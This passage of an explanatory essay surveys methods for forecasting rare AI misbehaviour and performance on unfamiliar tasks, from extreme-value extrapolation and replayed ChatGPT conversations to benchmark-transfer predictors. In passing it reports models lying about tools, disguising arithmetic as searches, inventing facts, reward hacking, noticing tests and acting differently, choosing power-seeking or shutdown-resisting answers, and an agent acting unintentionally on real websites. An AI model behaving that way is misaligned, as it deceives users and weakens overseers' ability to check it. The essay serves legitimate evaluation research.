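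Suppose the shop's 1-in-100 email has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and its 1-in-1,000 email has one of 0.001. A line through just these two points has *a* = −8.00 and *b* = −22.38. For the 1-in-100,000 email, log *n* is 11.51, so

$$\psi=-\frac{11.51-22.38}{-8.00}\approx-1.36,\qquad p=e^{-e^{1.36}}\approx0.02$$

A quick calculation can check this. The two probabilities are 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>, and on this line each tenfold increase in emails multiplies the exponent by three quarters. The exponents are then −4, −3, −2.25 and −1.69, and 10<sup>−1.69</sup> is about 0.02. No email in the test had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of prompting a false claim, but among 100,000 emails the manager should expect one with a chance of about 1 in 50.

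Many low-risk queries can together pose more danger than the worst single query. If 100,000 customers each send an email with an elicitation probability of 0.00001, there is a 63% chance of at least one false claim. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, by drawing a probability for each future query from the test results and the extended line.

### Why the line should be straight

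Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem is about what happens to the maximum as the number of values grows. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into any fixed distribution, that distribution has one of three shapes. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, under which the chance that the maximum is below *x* is

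$$e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}$$

where *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. The straight line follows in two steps. The maximum of *n* scores is below *x* only if all *n* are, which has a probability of (1 − *S*(*x*))<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*nS*(*x*)</sup> when *S*(*x*) is small. Setting this equal to the Gumbel formula and taking logarithms gives

$$\log S(x)=-\frac{x}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta}-\log n$$

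For any fixed *n* this is a straight line in *x* with a slope of −1/*β*.

The theorem does not show that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape rather than one of the other two, which would bend the line. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel shape by analogy with scaling laws, which relate the logarithm of a model's loss to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Trying more queries is a little like training for longer, so the analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the scores follow this shape. The theorem also doesn't specify how many queries a developer needs before the ten highest scores lie on the straight part. If the scores followed a bell curve, for example, their maximum would approach the Gumbel shape only slowly. The line would still be bending downwards, so extending it straight would give forecasts that were too high.

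### How the tail forecasts did

In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they usually measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes a single pass through the model but misses every other wording of that answer.

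The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the developer may release a model that should have stayed in testing. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts were wrong by factors of well over 100. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

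A smaller experiment ran Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each query and counted the replies that contained the key piece of information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce such a reply more than half the time. Another experiment varied the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, such as sales or medical advice, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. The advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

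All this assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but people trying to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending it by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

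### Cheaper estimates of rare behaviour

To see a behaviour with a probability of 0.0001 even once, the manager would need about 10,000 replies to the same email. Doing this for 1,000 emails would take ten million replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each bad reply by how much less likely the original was to write it:

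$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of replies, *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply *x*, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the reply is bad and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model makes a false claim in 200 of 1,000 replies, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of those 200 replies. The estimate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0001.

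The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain no example of the behaviour 95% of the time. Like methods that work from the weights alone, this one requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but a customer usually can't.

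Angell and colleagues also showed how much a short test can miss. They gave small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. One request had about a 1 in 7 million chance of getting a harmful answer from this model, but an ordinary paraphrase of it had about a 1 in 700 chance. An estimate for one email is therefore a poor guide even to the same question worded differently by another customer.

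A large enough set of wordings can still help predict the risk of others. Angell and colleagues measured the risk of 30% of 7,725 paraphrases and used the results to accurately predict how likely the rest were to include a query above various levels of risk. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the unmeasured queries closely resembled measured ones, which made the task much easier than predicting risk on a new subject.

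Outsiders can estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour, without access to its parameters, by narrowing the search in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start from randomly generated prompts, keep those with the worst results, make variations whose results are at least as bad, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of two stages and 30% of the final set produce the full behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies. They warn against treating these probabilities, which are relative to their artificial prompts, as rates in real use.

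*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues unchanged, but fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate. This doesn't necessarily make the model fail less often, but it gives the developer a better idea of what to prepare for.

### Replaying real conversations

The surest way to get test queries that resemble real ones is to use real ones. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe how it would work for a new model, X, that is about to replace an older one, Y:

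1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with Y, after removing details that identify the users. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Add any to the list of known kinds, and write fixed instructions that another model will use to recognise each.
4. Count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
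5. If OpenAI releases X, apply the same instructions to its real conversations and compare the rates.

Nobody has to guess what users will ask, and the last step can show that the forecast was wrong. Standard safety tests rarely allow such a check, because a model's failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts does not measure how often it will fail on ordinary ones.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to be working in the background. It excluded conversations with attached files, conversations from business accounts, and use through the API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the models. The data would therefore not include a shop that connected its email system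 to OpenAI's models through the API.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### Direction, size and the simplest rival

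The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's standard alternative is a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The two methods had nine categories of misbehaviour in common, which gave 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of these, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the standard prompts did so in 7. Three of the standard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had passed every test prompt, so the results could not show a change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the standard prompts in 16.

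The forecast rates also correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some of these behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common from the rare will have one. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply reusing the GPT-5.2 rates.

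Overall, the simulation did no better than reusing the old rates (*p* = 0.66; a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an improvement), although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
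| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The overall result depended mostly on three of these categories. Lies about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. It was badly wrong about made-up facts and calculator hacking, predicting a fall in both rates when they rose. Many of the other categories hardly changed, so their old rates were already good forecasts.

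In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in any of the releases. They found in retrospect that the automated search in step 3 would have caught it before that release. The method could therefore detect the behaviour, even though it later gave an inaccurate estimate of the rate.

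The team found a mistake in each of the two rival forecasts, and correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse by comparison. The simulation still estimated rates better than the standard prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the team does not treat that result as confirmed because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people said different things to it than they had to GPT-5.2. It can also be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

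$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}}=\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}}\times\frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{replay of GPT-5.2's conversations}}$$

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, a replay of the newer conversations gives 12, and the observed rate is 30. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 (12/10) and the simulated conditions for a factor of 2.5 (30/12), which multiply to the threefold difference between the forecast and the observed rate. The two factors can also partly cancel, if one is above 1 and the other below 1.

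Most of the largest errors in the study came from the simulated conditions. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because the simulation ran the model through different software from the public service, a problem they have since fixed. Web searches are a more lasting problem because a page may have changed since the original conversation. Rates also drift while a single model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The team now thinks more recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

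OpenAI has since used the method before other releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful mental-health responses falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI measured this by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so the figure excludes any error from changes in what people ask. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. If this keeps happening, the method will lose its main advantage over ordinary tests, which is that people can compare the forecast with the outcome.

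### Behaviours too rare to appear

A replay can reveal only misbehaviour that is frequent enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages for known kinds of misbehaviour. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more cases, because somebody has to notice the pattern. For the check on GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003%, about 1 in 35,000, would occur about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations, so it would almost certainly reach ten. They found nothing new and concluded that no new misalignment occurred at that rate or higher. But the only evidence for their assumption is that the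 search would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a later version could replay more of the riskier conversations and then correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does with replies. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolate from them. This would combine realistic queries with a way to estimate rates too low for replay alone to detect, but it would require running the model many times on each conversation.

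### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It raises the practical concern that a model has learned to behave well only while someone is checking.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that this was a test of its alignment and, separately, for any thoughts about how people were monitoring or grading it. The table includes tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims, and for reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the task properly.

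| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about monitoring or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

On all three measures, replayed conversations were far closer to real ones than the alignment tests were, which makes sense because everything before the final reply was real. The judge mostly recognised tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the solution under a particular filename. Some of the cases where it mistook real conversations for tests were understandable, because users had been trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork.

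The third column is better evidence of a problem, because a judge's ability to identify a test when asked doesn't show that a model will notice one by itself and act differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average influence of reasoning about being tested on the model's decisions was 73 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. But another model estimated these figures by reading the chain of thought, which may not mention everything that affected the answer.

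The problem has become more serious with newer models. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, Apollo found higher rates of evaluation awareness and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. Astra's chain of thought was also much harder to monitor. That affects replays as well as tests, because several of the 20 categories depend on the chain of thought. For example, a grader can tell that a model made up a fact on purpose only if its reasoning shows that it knew it was doing so.

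### Agents and tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending requests to websites, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. Recreating the files and websites as they were is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (2026), reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

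Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results of each action. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, asking a judge to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at that point, a database of past results and read-only access to some online services. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

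The original session helps the simulator most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent opens a file that the old one never touched, a copy of the code can supply the true contents, but if it messages a supplier whom nobody has ever contacted, the simulator has to invent the reply.

### Uses that do not exist yet

Conversations with an old model cover only what people wanted from it or thought it could do. The shop would learn almost nothing about cookers from its refund emails. The release may also change what people ask. Once customers hear that the new model can diagnose a fault from a photograph, they will start sending photographs of their burners, and the old emails contain none to replay. Most replays also stop after one reply, so they leave out how customers would respond to the new model's advice and what it would say next.

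WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy forecasts lose when they rely on an older sample. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and the forecasts picked the better behaved of two models 64% of the time. That is a fairly small loss for conversations up to three years old, and it means outside researchers can make useful forecasts without OpenAI's private data. But people were typing questions into a chat window in both periods, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate a replay would be if people began using the model for something else. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in what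 models can do.

A developer can add a new use to the replay only after people have started using the model for it. Releasing the model to a small group first would provide those conversations sooner. The shop could let the model answer a few hundred cooker emails, with a gas engineer reading each reply before it went out, and base its next forecast on those exchanges.

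## Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Before the shop receives its first email about a cooker, its manager has no conversations to replay and no error rate to extrapolate. But the model has results from other tasks, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises with a scoring rule. Several methods use such results to predict how a model will do on a task it has not yet tried. They all need a link between the old task and the new one, and they differ mainly in where they find that link.

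### Old and new scores on a line

Other models' scores may help predict how a model's performance on a familiar test will carry over to an unfamiliar one. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a model's old score predicted its new one well.

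Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern for several other changes, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. They plotted each model as a point, with its old accuracy on one axis and its new accuracy on the other. The points lay close to a straight line after a standard conversion:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b$$

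Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the points. Applying Φ<sup>−1</sup> stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose models that score 70% and 80% on the old pictures score 58% and 70% on the new ones. The line then predicts about 64% for a model that scores 75% on the old pictures. The points lay much closer to the line than domain-shift bounds would suggest.

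Drawing the line requires testing several models on the new pictures and knowing the right answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate the line without the right answers. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two models agree with each other follows nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured from the models' answers alone.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between old and new scores for some pictures with artificial noise, and for slides of tumour tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which models with higher old scores had lower new scores. This can happen if a model improves its old score by relying on a cue that works only on the old data, such as the background behind a bird. OpenAI's CLIP, which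 learned from pictures and captions on the web, did much better on new pictures than the line for ordinary ImageNet models predicted.

It is often unclear whether a language model's training data included the "old" questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, while the leading models did about as well as before. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a high probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests partial memorisation. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared over 350 models on questions about written passages. A model's score on the old questions was often enough to predict its score on the new ones, but models that had not been fully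 fine-tuned on the old questions were more robust to the change.

In all these studies, the new test was another version of the old one. Handling emails about cookers is a different task from handling emails about refunds, and scores on two unrelated tasks may have no linear relationship.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, compare tasks by what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above" and described every level. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because a model that gets each easy sum right 95%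 of the time gets all ten sums in a question right only 60% of the time, even though ten sums need no more mathematical ability than one.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, by the level of each ability they require. For example, if Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 means complete agreement.

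Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level, leaving out questions that rate higher on any other scale. This rate falls along an S-shaped curve as the level rises. They define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Evaluators can then compare a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5% of GSM8K problems correctly. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it answered 13.3% correctly.

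A benchmark's name is a much worse guide. The same model scored 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The scores are close, but GPQA requires less reasoning and much more knowledge of science. MedCalcBench was designed to measure medical calculation, but it turned out to measure mostly whether a model can find the relevant details in a long text. A hospital that took a high score on it as evidence of medical knowledge could easily make a bad forecast.

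### How far the ratings carry

To predict success on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. It takes the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that a particular model will succeed. Like other assessors, it learns from the model's past results, and nobody needs to run the model on the new question or know the right answer.

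The forecasts were scored with AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher forecast than a question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Where the test questions came from | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to train the predictor | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
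| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

Predicting the same success rate as last time has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every question the same forecast. A stronger baseline was a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the wording of the question. Its AUROC matched that of the ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, where its calibration error was 7.5 points, and it fell much further on new benchmarks. The model probably learned shortcuts from the wording that worked only for the tasks it had seen.

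The forecasts got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for models that reason at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They suggest that 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and that too few questions were hard enough to show where the strongest models fail. The second problem must be worse now. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, got 84% of the questions right, and current models would presumably leave a predictor even fewer failures to learn from.

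The manager could write 50 plausible questions about cookers, have a model rate them and get a forecast for each. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one email the model will answer wrongly and one it will answer correctly, the forecast puts them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That is good enough to decide which replies a gas engineer should check first, but not to send the rest unchecked. The 20 benchmarks also consist of questions with agreed answers, whereas a customer may leave out the most important fact. The 50 questions are themselves a guess about what customers will write.

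### Abilities inferred from scores

Somebody had to decide what those 18 scales should be. Latent-factor models infer abilities from the scores themselves, much as psychologists infer a few personality traits from the answers to a long questionnaire. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the method attributes both results to a shared ability. In matrix form,

$$B=LF+E$$

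where *B* holds every model's score on every test, *F* holds each model's abilities and *L* shows how strongly each test depends on each ability. *E* covers quirks of single tests, such as confusing instructions.

Suppose a test has weights of 0.5 and 1 on two abilities, and a model scores 1.2 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1. An S-shaped curve converts this to a 73% chance of answering correctly without guessing. If each question has four options, guessing raises the expected score to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

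Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. Kearns's version makes the abilities depend partly on a language model's size, because the main "ability" in earlier versions largely reflected size. To test it, Kearns left out one part at a time, inferred the abilities from the other 18, and predicted scores on the missing part. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that assumes tests have no quirks of their own and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The lead over the rival method was small enough to be due to chance. The errors are on a converted scale, so they do not translate directly into percentage points.

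The errors varied enormously between parts. The error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins, but 5.88 for working out when somebody had been free during the day. The penguin questions closely resemble another part, about lists of coloured objects, and models' scores on the two had a correlation of 0.93. The other 18 parts therefore contained most of the information Kearns needed to predict the penguin scores. Performance on a task that resembles nothing in the collection is much harder to predict, and forecasts would be most useful for such tasks.

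Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task, which came from about 3,500 models, to estimate how much the task depended on each ability, and then predicted the top 20%. This tests only how well the method predicts the strongest models' performance on a task that thousands of weaker models have already tried, rather than on a completely new one. Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of two earlier factor studies, which they think offer only a qualitative guess about new tasks.

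### Predictors that stay in their own domain

A predictor can also use the model's behaviour during the task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) trained one to judge whether an agent would succeed from its actions and the response to each. For every new task, the predictor needs a few runs with known outcomes, usually four successes and four failures. It turns each run into a list of numbers, averages the successes and failures separately, and checks which average a further run is closer to. Judging a run this way should be easier than forecasting its outcome before the agent starts.

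The predictor worked well on new models. When Gill and colleagues trained it on one model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795. Training on two models raised this to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached on models included in its training data. All the models had worked on the same collection of tasks, so a new model's runs probably still contained many steps similar to those in the training data.

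On new benchmarks, however, training on other benchmarks left the predictor no better than an untrained version with random parameters in every test, and usually worse, apparently because it lost distinctions that the random version happened to keep. The study used three benchmarks, which covered customer service, calls to software functions and medical diagnosis. On diagnosis, the untrained version scored 0.678. The predictor scored 0.619 after training on customer service, and 0.623 after training on function calls as well. Training on diagnosis itself raised the score to 0.793.

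Some errors in predicting whether a diagnosis would be correct were unavoidable. When Gill and colleagues had GPT-5-mini repeat its final diagnosis ten times after the same patient interview, the ten diagnoses were all correct or all incorrect for only 40% of interviews. For the rest, the outcome depended partly on the random choice of tokens. The figure was 95% for the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, so a predictor that reads the interview has far more information about the outcome.

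### A planning model in two new domains

A model's own skills may also fail to transfer to new domains. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on planning problems from ten domains, including stacking blocks, running a ferry and parking cars. A separate program counted a plan as valid only if every action was allowed and the plan reached its goal. On new problems from the same ten domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid, but none were valid on 500 problems from two domains that were not in its training data.

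The failed plans mostly followed the rules of the new domains but looped without reaching the goal. The model was also sensitive to formatting that does not change a plan's meaning. When Belcamino and colleagues removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans used in training, the share of valid plans for stacking blocks fell from 90% to 4%.

This shows that a model can score highly across ten domains and fail completely in an eleventh, so nobody can predict its performance in a new domain from that score without knowing more about the model. It is weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, because the 500 problems came from only two domains. A model that could handle half of all new domains would still have a 25% chance of failing in both. Belcamino and colleagues also say that a larger model or more varied training might do better.

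The result is therefore a poor basis for predicting frontier systems, which are far larger and train on a much wider range of material. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Its performance dropped when they replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones, so it was still sensitive to wording. GPT-5 had probably seen these well-known domains in training, so its success is not good evidence about unfamiliar ones either. To test how a frontier model handles unfamiliar tasks, researchers have to build tasks it cannot have seen.

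### The setup around the model

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1%. The same models were already good at mathematics and programming, so a forecast based on their scores in those subjects would probably have been far too high.

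Someone who relied on the March result for long could make the opposite mistake, because developers can study the public games and train new models on similar ones. A benchmark built from new games therefore best measures performance on unfamiliar tasks in its first weeks.

A model's score also depends on its setup, meaning the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers from earlier turns. Gill and colleagues took medical cases that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and removed its ability to order medical tests. The success rate clearly fell, by more than 10 percentage points, in 43 of 112 cases for DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 26 of 150 for GPT-5-mini. A forecast based on a model's record with the tests could therefore be badly wrong for some cases without them. How two models rank on one setup is also a weak guide to which would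 do better in a product, where each developer can adapt the software to its own model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give a reason the surroundings can matter so much. If a question depends on something that happened after training, adjusting the model's parameters will help only if the data used for the adjustment contain the missing fact, whereas a search tool can look it up. They argue for this but don't measure it, and they acknowledge that one of their main results, that outside resources can only extend what a system can handle, is true by definition. In practice a tool can also do harm, for example if the search returns the manual for a different cooker.

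The same point applies to the demand ratings. If the shop lets its model search repair manuals, questions about burners need less stored knowledge but more skill at finding the right page. A predictor fitted to the model's record without the manuals could then be wrong about both. The shop would get a better forecast if it treated the model and its software as one system, collected a record for that system, and started a new record whenever either part changed.

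### What people expect

Most people who give a model a new job just try a few questions and judge from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. Participants learned whether an answer to one question was right, then reported whether this changed their expectations about another. Their judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict.

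Inferring ability on one task from success on another works better for people than for language models. Someone who can explain how gas pressure works can usually tell whether a flame is the wrong colour, but a model may only be able to do the first. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. People see a more capable model's good answers and rely on it for questions it gets wrong, whereas they avoid using a weaker model after seeing its obvious mistakes.

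Dreyfuss and Raux found in *Human Learning about AI* that people also apply their own sense of what is difficult to AI systems. Participants treated an AI system's failure on a task that people find easy as strong evidence that it was bad in general. Anyone who reasoned this way from the low scores first reported on ARC-AGI-3 would have concluded that the models could hardly write software, even though they were already writing it every day.

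Reading an answer closely doesn't necessarily help people judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People are better at judging what a question requires. The five raters who applied the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues had an average agreement of 0.83 before they discussed their ratings. The manager could therefore ask a gas engineer to rate the demands of a typical email about a cooker, then use a predictor fitted to the model's past results to estimate whether the model can meet them.

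## Extrapolating ability from small models to large ones

A predictor fitted to past results can't be used for a model that nobody has trained yet. Suppose the company that supplies the shop's model is planning a much larger one. The company can probably afford to train the larger model only once, so it first trains many small models and extrapolates from their results. This works well for predicting the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. It is much harder to predict whether the larger model will diagnose a faulty burner correctly.

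### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

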